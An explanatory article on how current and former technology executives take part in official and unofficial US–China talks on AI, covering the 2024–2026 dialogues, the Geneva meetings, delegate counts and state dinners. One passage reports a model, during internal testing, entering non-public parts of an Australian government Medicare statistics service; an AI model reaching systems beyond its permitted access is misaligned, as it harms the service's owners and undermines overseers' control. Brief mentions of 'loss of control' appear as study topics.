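# Technology executives in unofficial and diplomatic talks on AI between the United States and China

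## Official talks, unofficial talks and the roles executives play

The US and Chinese governments have held a few official talks about artificial intelligence since 2023. Private citizens of the two countries have met far more often. Scholars, retired generals, former diplomats and company staff discuss AI at closed meetings that think tanks and universities arrange, and they kept meeting during a long period when the governments were not talking. In 2026 American technology executives also appeared at summits between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping.

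Companies are involved in talks on AI between the United States and China because they make the technology. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have first-hand knowledge of their models that no ministry has. They also stand to gain or lose money from what the two governments decide. So does the American chip maker Nvidia, because US export controls (government limits on selling or sharing technology abroad) determine which of its AI chips Chinese customers may buy. People disagree about whether current or former executives from such firms belong in diplomacy with China. Much depends on what kind of talks they join and what they are there to do.

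### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part and whom they represent. Track I talks are official talks between governments, in which envoys speak for their governments. In May 2024, for example, American and Chinese envoys met behind closed doors in Geneva to lay out their approaches to AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*.

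Track II talks are unofficial talks between people who do not represent their governments. A convener, usually a think tank, university or private mediator, invites the participants, sets the agenda and runs the meeting. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several such talks on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sacks gave the usual reason for holding them, which is that people speak more candidly about sensitive matters when nobody expects a public consensus.

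Track 1.5 falls between the two. Private participants meet with officials, who attend in a personal capacity and cannot make binding commitments. From 2009 the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing ran such meetings on cybersecurity, attended by scholars and by officials from both countries. The labels are somewhat loose in practice. The Beijing institute belongs to the Chinese state, so a "private" Chinese participant may be much closer to government than an American one.

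The term Track II goes back to 1981, when the psychiatrist William Davidson and the American diplomat Joseph Montville used it in *Foreign Policy According to Freud*, an article for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. They argued, partly on psychological grounds, that officials who must protect a country have to assume the worst about an adversary, so people outside government should explore the best case. Louise Diamond and the former US ambassador John McDonald later expanded the two tracks to nine in their book *Multi-Track Diplomacy*, first published in 1991. Business has its own track, on the theory that commerce builds ties and channels between countries. By that definition, an executive contributes to diplomacy just by trading. The simpler labels are still in use, though, and an executive at an unofficial AI dialogue normally counts as a Track II participant like any other.

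### How an idea passes into policy

A private conversation changes nothing by itself. For it to matter, an idea has to pass from the unofficial dialogue into government policy, which researchers call transfer. In outline it goes like this:

1. Somebody raises an idea in a private discussion, where it commits nobody.
2. A participant reports to officials at home on the idea and on how the other side took it.
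3. Officials who like it try it out, often through the same unofficial dialogue, to learn whether the other government would reject it.
4. One government puts the idea forward officially, as its own proposal.

Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, told NPR how she and her colleagues had tested ideas in unofficial talks before using them in official ones. Direct talks between the two militaries broke off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In Track II dialogues, Beran and her colleagues suggested how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics, then took those ideas back into formal channels and negotiated. At their 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks.

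Beran's case starts in the middle of the list, because the ideas came from inside the government and officials used the unofficial dialogue to test them. It is a rather easy case, since nobody had to persuade an official to listen. An idea that starts with a professor or an engineer has to go through more steps and can fail at any of them, most obviously when the participant has no contacts in government. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue that the Center for Strategic and International Studies runs, told NPR that such talks need some government support on both sides to work at all.

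The second step, reporting back to officials, matters most when the participant is an executive, because whoever reports back chooses what to include, and a company may have a strong interest in which ideas officials hear.

### What an executive may be there to do

The word "executive" covers several jobs in these contacts, and arguments about companies in diplomacy often go wrong by mixing them up.

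A technical expert explains how models behave, how developers test them and what can go wrong. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), cites the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who argues that a senior Chinese delegate would help only if each delegation also included people who know AI, cyber operations and intelligence well, including some with "lab-level expertise". That phrase leaves open whether the labs' own staff should supply the expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander call instead for qualified experts from government agencies.

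A dialogue delegate sits on one side of an unofficial dialogue, sometimes for years, answering technical questions and discussing the rest of the agenda, including policy on which the delegate's employer has a view. A funder pays for the meetings and may never attend one. Diamond and McDonald also gave funding its own track, and it seems worth keeping separate because a donor's money can influence who gets invited even if the donor never speaks. A messenger carries a point from one government to the other, or from Chinese contacts to officials in Washington.

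A summit guest travels or dines with a national leader. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was not on the White House's initial list of 16 business leaders for Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, but boarded the presidential aircraft during a refuelling stop in Alaska, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. A guest has access, and perhaps a few minutes of a president's attention, but travelling with the president is not evidence of taking part in the negotiations.

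The last role is the petitioner, who wants something from a government, such as an export licence or a softer rule. Petitioners are lobbying in the ordinary sense of trying to influence a government decision in their own interest or a client's, though US statutes define lobbying more narrowly. One person can play several of these roles in a single evening. An executive who explains to a minister over dinner why a chip restriction will fail is giving expert advice and may also be petitioning, and an observer could not easily tell the two apart.

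Serving and former executives differ in what they can promise and what they stand to gain. A serving executive can commit the company. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that when a Chinese think tank asked for access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, chief executive Dario Amodei refused on the spot, which settled the matter. A former executive could only have offered an opinion. But a serving executive also owes duties to the company, which may have licence applications pending with the officials who will read the report of the meeting.

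Former executives can speak more freely than serving ones, and nobody need take their words as company policy. Their inside knowledge becomes outdated quickly because leading models change every few months. Many also keep shares, board seats or investments, so they are not necessarily disinterested. An executive's status can also change between meetings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that Huang attended the 2026 Beijing and Washington summits as Nvidia's serving chief. He had resigned by the time the presidents met in Shenzhen that November.

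### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. What followed was modest, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre.

The first round of official talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, produced no joint statement or project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, calls this unsurprising because relations were already competitive and tense. The two governments also approached the talks differently. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, supported by the technology and industry ministries. The National Security Council and the State Department led the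 American delegation, which included specialists in technology and security. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch that drifted into politics and trade.

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some participants partly credit Track II talks for this understanding, which was not a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side already thought the restraint sensible for its own reasons, and that they had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

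After the Geneva meeting, the US and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risk for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called this remarkable, given how fast the technology was developing.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, before the White House formally announced it. Trump's remarks, which Geopolitechs reproduces, were lukewarm. He said some guardrails would be good but are hard to agree on with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was keener and expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks took about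 eighteen weeks to begin.

On 20 September 2026, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) places the meeting at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase, so even Track I talks took place in a private company's building. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month, and the governments announced a regular official dialogue on advanced AI, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident.

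The White House published its version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to its brief passage on the dialogue, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November. The fact sheet also records an agreement to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is the same in substance but uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

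Neither government has defined an incident. Nobody knows how serious one must be to justify using the channel, or what a warning would contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington also set limits on the dialogue straight away. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

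Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. By Bessent's account, the main result on AI was a pledge about its military use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his account from the following day, but the scope of the pledge varies within it. In one sentence, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in another the rule covers only major military operations. The difference is large because armed forces could use AI for many decisions that fall well short of a major operation.

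The Chinese account is less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The report mentions no military pledge. The leaders may well have agreed to one, but the public evidence for its terms comes from the American side, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

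It is also unclear whether the November round of the Super Intelligence Dialogue was held as a separate meeting. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Korea Times had interpreted the promised "next exchange" as the leaders' meeting itself. Neither Bessent's nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit mentions a session of the dialogue. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

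### Who leads, and where companies fit

Bessent and He led the New York talks, and Bessent has been the dialogue's main American spokesman since. The September announcements name no permanent head on either side, but the choice of Bessent and He marks a change from 2024, when diplomats and security staff handled AI. In September 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At least some of the officials who discuss AI safety now also discuss tariffs and market access. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged in July that export controls stay out of the safety talks. That separation looks harder to keep when Bessent and He handle both trade and AI, and their dual role puts companies' commercial concerns closer to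 the safety agenda than they were in Geneva.

No company has a formal role in the dialogue or the channel. The fact sheet's sentences on them mention only the two countries, as does Xinhua's announcement. Yet the work the governments have described would be difficult without companies. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. In the United States, developers run most of those tests, and Bessent had said in May that everything they did with the government was voluntary.

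The incident channel depends on developers in the same way. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, while its staff were training and testing a model internally, the model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company said it had seen no sign that the model reached individual patients' records. If something similar happened to a Chinese system, the developer would probably know before Washington did, and Washington could warn Beijing only after the developer reported it. The September announcements don't cover how the developer would make that report.

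## How the unofficial dialogues on AI are organised

Company staff have no formal place in the official talks, but some have taken part in unofficial ones. According to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and Western countries. With no common rules, each convener decides who attends, who pays and how much to make public. Company staff make up more than half of some delegations, while other published participant lists include none.

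### Conveners and donors

The dialogues usually pair an American institution with a Chinese one. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) credits the project to the Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and the retired American commander John Allen. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by 2026, according to CISS.

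Other conveners range from an investment fund to a private mediation firm. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund. Sarah Beran, the former White House official who tested ideas in Track II talks, was about to become the committee's president in September 2026, NPR reported. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, convenes dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts (Singer, 2026). The mediation firm brokered the best-known meetings that AI companies attended.

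The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The first is the investor Nicolas Berggruen's think tank, and the second is the charity of the Australian mining billionaires Andrew and Nicola Forrest. Neither is an AI company. It's harder to find out who funds the other dialogues. The joint texts of the National Committee's dialogue, for instance, list every delegate but no donor, so they don't show whether a technology firm contributes.

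### Choosing delegates and topics

Xiao and Zhu describe the organisers of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue jointly settling venues, topics, formats and participants through "friendly consultations". The two teams have met about twice a year, online during the pandemic and in third countries when in person. The same people tend to come back, and a Brookings transcript (2025) describes "consistent teams" across two US administrations. This continuity probably matters, because a delegate who attends only once could easily see no progress. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a member of the American team, recalled meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden jumps in progress.

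*International AI safety dialogues*, a paper from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that organisers choose participants who will engage constructively and respect the dialogue's norms. It suggests splitting a deadlocked group into smaller working groups. It also favours inviting people from other countries, even when the main goal is to improve safety in the United States and China.

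This advice is sensible for getting through a meeting, but it also filters out people who think the dialogues are pointless, including some who have negotiated with China professionally. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked two groups to rate 12 possible topics for official talks on AI safety. The first was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and the second was six participants in Track II or AI safety work. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. Thirteen people drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts are weak evidence, though the gap is in the direction one would expect if dialogues select for optimists.

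Agendas often start with vocabulary. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept finding that they used the same words for different things, so they set up a working group on terms. Tsinghua's experts proposed 64 terms and Brookings' 42, and the two sides reached a joint interpretation of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024). At a meeting in Munich in February 2024 they worked through the first six, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published rather than negotiating a single definition of each term, and the comparison showed where the two militaries differed.

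Once the terms are clear enough, organisers often use hypothetical cases. Real examples of military AI going wrong are scarce or secret, so the Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote scenarios involving autonomous weapons, systems in space and the deep ocean, and language models that advise commanders.

Participants in another series, which met in Thailand in May 2024, described one of their exercises in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. There are two fictional countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". A weapon from one hits an aircraft from the other and kills the pilot, and the country that owns the weapon insists that the algorithm made a mistake. The players saw that nobody would believe this unless that country had already done a great deal of work on testing and openness. A former senior US official said the exercise pushed the Chinese participants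 from general principles towards detail, and the group went on to draft standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

Talks with that kind of agenda need engineers. A retired diplomat can discuss whether humans should control weapons, but someone also has to know what error rate a test can detect. Military laboratories and universities employ such engineers too, so they don't have to come from a frontier developer.

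### Secrecy, joint texts and briefings

The National Committee's dialogue is off the record, so delegates' remarks are not public, though their names are. Many policy meetings use the somewhat looser Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Other dialogues also protect identities. Tsinghua's published team list, for example, ends with a note that "a few important team members" prefer to stay unnamed.

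Confidentiality keeps little from the two governments. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information, and didn't mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing faster. Company delegates have more reason to be uncomfortable, since they would be unwise to rely on confidentiality to hide a remark about an unreleased model from a government, even though it may keep the remark out of the newspapers.

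Some groups write a joint text, while others publish nothing. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its partner issue a "consensus agreement" after each round, with recommendations to both governments. The first of the three most recent, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2023), attributes disputed views to the delegation that held them. The Chinese side tied fruitful cooperation on AI to agreement about US chip restrictions. The American side wanted China to stop detaining foreign businesspeople or barring them from leaving. Both delegations endorsed a recommendation against national-security export restrictions on AI chips, which many officials in Washington would not have accepted.

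Technical texts take longer to produce. The Center for a New American Security in Washington published *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) after nearly two years of discussion and revision among American, Chinese and other delegations. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published reports on terminology, and members of both teams contributed to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson).

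Organisers brief their governments too. Before the Thailand meeting, the American team discussed its plans with the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices and arranged to report back afterwards. Much of the reporting is casual. One participant described going to see old colleagues and debriefing them "over a beer". Brookings and Tsinghua are more formal. They invite official observers and submit summary reports to government departments. R. David Edelman, another member of the American team, argues that governments like the arrangement because they keep "total deniability" and can adopt some of the experts' suggestions or ignore them all.

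Retired generals and diplomats have former colleagues in government. An AI company researcher without such contacts is likely to depend for access to officials on the convener or the company's government relations staff, whose job is to represent the company.

### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, staff from the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian firm, met Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss AI safety. The *Financial Times* first reported the meetings in January 2024. Other outlets, including Firstpost (2024) on 12 January, repeated that story, so their accounts aren't independent confirmation.

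The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that had worked on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the talks. The companies sent scientists and policy experts, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The headline is misleading, because the accounts list no Chinese company among the participants. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. DailyAI reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest technology companies, were absent, and that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. None of these accounts names the delegates or gives their number, so they do not show how senior the company staff were.

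The participants talked about the technology's risks, including misinformation and harm to society, and about spending more on safety research. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that they also discussed policy proposals that were under consideration at two international meetings, a UN Security Council session on AI in July and the British AI Safety Summit in November. One participant argued that international safety standards were impossible unless this group of actors agreed, and that others would follow if it did.

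That was a large claim for a meeting that no Chinese developer attended. OpenAI's staff could take an idea back to the people training the company's models, while a Tsinghua professor could take it to officials, and perhaps to former students in industry, but could not make promises for Baidu.

A participant told the *Financial Times* that the organisers briefed White House, British and Chinese officials before going ahead, so the meetings were secret only from the public. The briefings do not show that the governments approved of the meetings, and no government has published instructions to the delegates. The Chinese embassy in London expressed general support for discussing AI governance. DailyAI relayed a suggestion that the meetings helped to start later dialogues on fitting AI systems to laws and social norms, but this is hard to check because the accounts describe no joint text.

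### Who attends the digital economy dialogue

The organisers of the National Committee's dialogue publish the delegate lists, so participants can be counted accurately. The sixth round took place in Suzhou in December 2023, the seventh in Washington in October 2024 and the eighth in Beijing in October 2025. Besides AI, the delegates discussed semiconductors and data and, in later rounds, electric cars and wireless networks.

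The table places each delegate once, by the first post listed. The heads of the two convening organisations, Xu Lin of the China-U.S. Green Fund and Stephen Orlins of the National Committee, share a separate row.

| Delegates from | China 2023 | US 2023 | China 2024 | US 2024 | China 2025 | US 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, consultancies and investors | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Industry associations | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
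| Universities | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Think tanks and research institutes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Government bodies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convening organisations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 16 | 8 |

Over the three rounds, people from companies filled 14 of the 26 American seats and 5 of the 39 Chinese seats. Counting Xu, who chairs an investment fund, would raise the Chinese figure to 8. Several delegates attended all three rounds and are counted three times. One of them was Paul Triolo, the analyst who wanted "lab-level expertise" in official delegations.

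People from consultancies, finance or insurance held all 14 seats for American companies, including delegates from the private equity firm Vista and the insurer Chubb. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Nvidia. The Chinese company delegates included a vice-president of the database firm PingCAP and a researcher from the cybersecurity firm Qi-An-Xin. In three years of joint recommendations on AI, no delegate from either country was listed as working for a company that trains the most capable models.

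Consultants are not necessarily more neutral than developers. A consultancy that advises foreign firms in China has clients with a direct interest in lower trade barriers. That interest is harder to see than Nvidia's would be, because the participant lists name the consultancy but not its clients.

The lists also leave out former government posts, although the organisers describe the participants as "former officials and experts". Dennis Blair, who led the American side in all three rounds, is listed as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina, but he is also a retired admiral and was President Barack Obama's first director of national intelligence. Counting the former officials would require checking each delegate's biography.

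Of the two Chinese participants listed under government bodies, the one in 2023 was a member of an advisory committee on state informatization. The other, in 2024, was You Jing, who ran the foreign exchange office of Beijing's municipal bureau for the economy and information technology. Because a serving city official took part, the 2024 round would count as Track 1.5 under a strict classification, although the conveners called it Track II.

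The delegates seem to have noticed the absence of company representatives. In 2023 they recommended a Track 1.5 process that would include them. In 2025 they asked for a high-level dialogue among leading labs and AI safety experts on "loss of control" (AI systems escaping human direction). They also wanted future dialogues to include AI companies and telecommunications operators, and suggested turning their own discussion of commercial AI into a separate dialogue.

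### Company people in the security and science dialogues

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has published less about its membership. Tsinghua's 2024 list names 17 people on the Chinese team, none with a company affiliation. They are mostly scholars of international relations, with a few technical and legal academics and two retired senior colonels. The unnamed members could include someone from industry. On the American side, the known participants are largely think-tank experts and former officials. Chris Meserole, whom China Daily describes as a founding member, was a Brookings expert, not a company's delegate, when the dialogue began. He later became head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

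Published descriptions suggest that the Thailand meeting was more open to business. It appears to belong to a series that the Center for a New American Security runs with INHR, an organisation that convenes international dialogues, as the date, place and subject match. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) lists private-sector professionals among the participants, alongside retired generals and diplomats from 13 countries. In May 2024 the series gained a working group on AI and biological risks, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. The Center for a New American Security mentions delegates with corporate backgrounds. Neither organisation gives a number, and a delegate with a "corporate background" could be a former employee. DefenseScoop's two sources for the meeting were Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and the unnamed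 former official.

Most participants in Track II talks on AI are foreign-policy and military professionals, according to China-US Focus. Talks about weapons naturally draw such people, but few of them would know from experience how a commercial language model behaves in testing.

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, bring together researchers from China and the West to discuss extreme risks. Participants usually sign a public statement at the end. The series began in Britain in October 2023 and moved to Beijing in March 2024. According to IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, some signatories of the Beijing statement came from companies. Scientists sign as individuals, so a company researcher's signature shows that the researcher agrees but doesn't commit the employer. It also lets outsiders see that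 the researcher attended, which they can't do for the Geneva talks.

Much less is known about the talks in summer 2026. Samm Sacks called those in Shanghai and Beijing "very substantive" but did not tell NPR who else was present, and nobody has published a count of company delegates. Some of the talks may have coincided with the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai each July. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes how the 2025 conference had become a hub for workshops and policy dialogues because so many people from industry, universities and government were already in the city.

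A larger event that summer is better documented, although it was about US-China relations in general rather than AI. On 25 August the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, hosted a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, reported about 40 attendees, including Chinese officials, scholars and American business figures, but did not say how many came from business.

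### Why Chinese companies are scarce

The most common explanation is that Chinese executives can't easily travel, and some evidence supports it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from visiting the United States because they worried that travellers might reveal confidential information or be detained by the US as leverage. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings on return. This was advice, not a blanket ban, but a founder who depends on official goodwill would need a good reason to ignore it.

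Travel can't fully explain why so few Chinese companies take part. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were already absent from the Geneva meetings, which took place more than a year before that report. The digital economy dialogue met in Beijing in October 2025, so Chinese delegates didn't need to cross a border. Only two of the 16 came from companies. One was an executive of a silicon wafer group, and the other was a director of a bank and of an airline's technology subsidiary.

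A likelier explanation is that the Chinese conveners, mostly universities and state-linked bodies, draw on people they already know. Chinese industry also tends to appear through intermediaries. Industry associations filled seven of the 39 Chinese seats in the digital economy dialogue, which is more than companies did. Zhang Li, a delegate in 2023, was president of a research institute under the industry ministry and a vice-president of the semiconductor association at the same time. An organiser with someone like that on the list may feel that industry is already covered. The arrangement has a cost, because an association official can describe what chip companies want but probably can't explain how a particular lab tests its models. (Some American critics add that Chinese delegates follow state direction whatever their employer.)

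Companies may also have their own reasons to stay away. The US government has put many Chinese technology firms on trade blacklists, and a senior executive who joins a dialogue on AI risk gains little and might attract attention from both governments. This is an inference from the companies' incentives, and no company has given it as its reason.

Alibaba is a partial exception. In May 2026 Fu Hongyu, who leads a research group for the company's technology ethics committee, appeared on the Tsinghua CISS podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), whose producers introduced the guests as experienced in Track II dialogues. One segment covered the first-hand experience that industry can bring. Fu works on policy and doesn't train models, but is a current employee of a major Chinese developer, so at least one such company lets its staff take part.

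Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in May 2026 that it had also become "increasingly difficult" to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Western industry groups can also leave Chinese firms out of their meetings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that international industry consortia either admit Chinese companies or create separate dialogues with them, particularly on content provenance (tracing where a piece of media came from). Developers could do this without an invitation from a university or mediator.

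### Former executives as go-betweens

Former executives avoid some of these difficulties because they need no employer's permission, and famous ones can meet officials whom a lab researcher could not. The two mentioned most often are Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, former chief research and strategy officer of Microsoft. Both worked closely with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who met Xi Jinping in Beijing in July 2023. The three wrote *Genesis* (2024), a book about AI.

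Their public activities are easy to establish. Schmidt spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for the United States and China to cooperate on keeping AI under human control. Neither man is on the National Committee's delegate lists for 2023, 2024 or 2025. A speech and a book show that they advocate cooperation and have senior contacts, but are weak evidence that either man has carried a message between the governments. Establishing that would require knowing what the message was, who sent it and who received it.

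John Thornton's involvement is better documented. Thornton, a former president of the investment bank Goldman Sachs and now a co-chair of the Asia Society's board, attended the August 2026 dialogue in Beijing, and Feng named him in the report on it. But the public record shows only that he took part, along with about 40 others, in a meeting on the whole relationship between the two countries.

The evidence about former officials is more specific. Beran described which ideas the White House tested in Track II talks and what happened next, and the Thailand participants explained whom they briefed at the Pentagon. A former executive may well do the same work in private, but outsiders could not easily check that person's financial interests, because no convener's published list of delegates includes their shareholdings.

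## Executives at leaders' meetings and on visits to China

Serving executives' attendance at meetings is easier to trace than that of former executives. In 2026, several serving executives joined Trump in Beijing and dined with both presidents at the White House. Reporters published who attended the dinner, where some of them sat and what they ate, but hardly any have reported what the executives said.

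These contacts are neither Track I nor Track II, because the guests don't negotiate for a government and no convener has brought them together to work on a problem. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agree on their topics before they meet, whereas a guest at a state dinner raises whatever seems useful, if there is a chance. The National Committee's dialogue ends with public recommendations, but a dinner produces no text, so the guests can't be held to anything and outsiders have nothing to check.

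The biggest difference from a Track II dialogue is that an executive at a leaders' meeting can speak directly to the president. Critics call this kind of access lobbying. An idea from a Track II dialogue usually reaches a leader only after experts and officials have examined it. Skipping that step is much faster, but there may be nobody at the meeting who knows enough to point out what is wrong with the idea.

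### The Beijing trip of May 2026

The business delegation on Trump's visit to Beijing included Tim Cook of Apple and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who joined late, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The article's summary also lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, but the main text names only Huang and Cook, so Altman's presence is doubtful.

The presidents agreed to hold official talks on AI and discussed working together on shared safety standards, but they signed nothing. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls, the subject that mattered most to Nvidia, had not come up.

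That statement covers only the talks between the governments. Huang could have discussed chips with Trump on the flight or with Chinese officials at a reception, and neither conversation would have left a public record. There is no public evidence that he did.

### The White House dinner for Xi

Trump gave a state dinner for Xi on 24 September 2026. Associated Press' *Trump's state dinner for Xi menu and list of who was invited* (2026) reproduces the guest list that the White House released. Excluding spouses and other relatives, the list has 35 guests from business, 15 of them from technology companies. The 15 included the heads of the American chip makers Nvidia, AMD, Micron and Qualcomm.

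Most of the large American AI developers were represented:

- OpenAI, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman
- Google, by chief executive Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin
- Meta, by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg
- Microsoft, by chief executive Satya Nadella
- xAI, in effect, by its founder Elon Musk, whom the list describes as chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla

The guest list included neither anyone from Anthropic nor Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not attend, but gives no reason. The guests from AI developers were founders and senior executives rather than the people who test models for dangerous behaviour.

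Unlike the American side, the Chinese side of the list has no company executives. It has 16 officials and aides besides Xi and his wife, Peng Liyuan. According to CNA's *Who's coming to dinner* (2026), a delegation of Chinese chief executives was reportedly being prepared a week before the visit, but Xi arrived without one. Several top Chinese executives reached Washington separately, The New York Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026) reported, citing three people who knew of their travel, but it was unclear whether anyone had invited them to the dinner. The unofficial dialogues have a similar imbalance.

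The officials on the list included Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who had opened the AI talks in New York four days earlier. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department issues US export licences, and Wang Wentao, China's commerce minister, were also there. An executive with a problem in either country was therefore in the same room as most of the relevant decision-makers.

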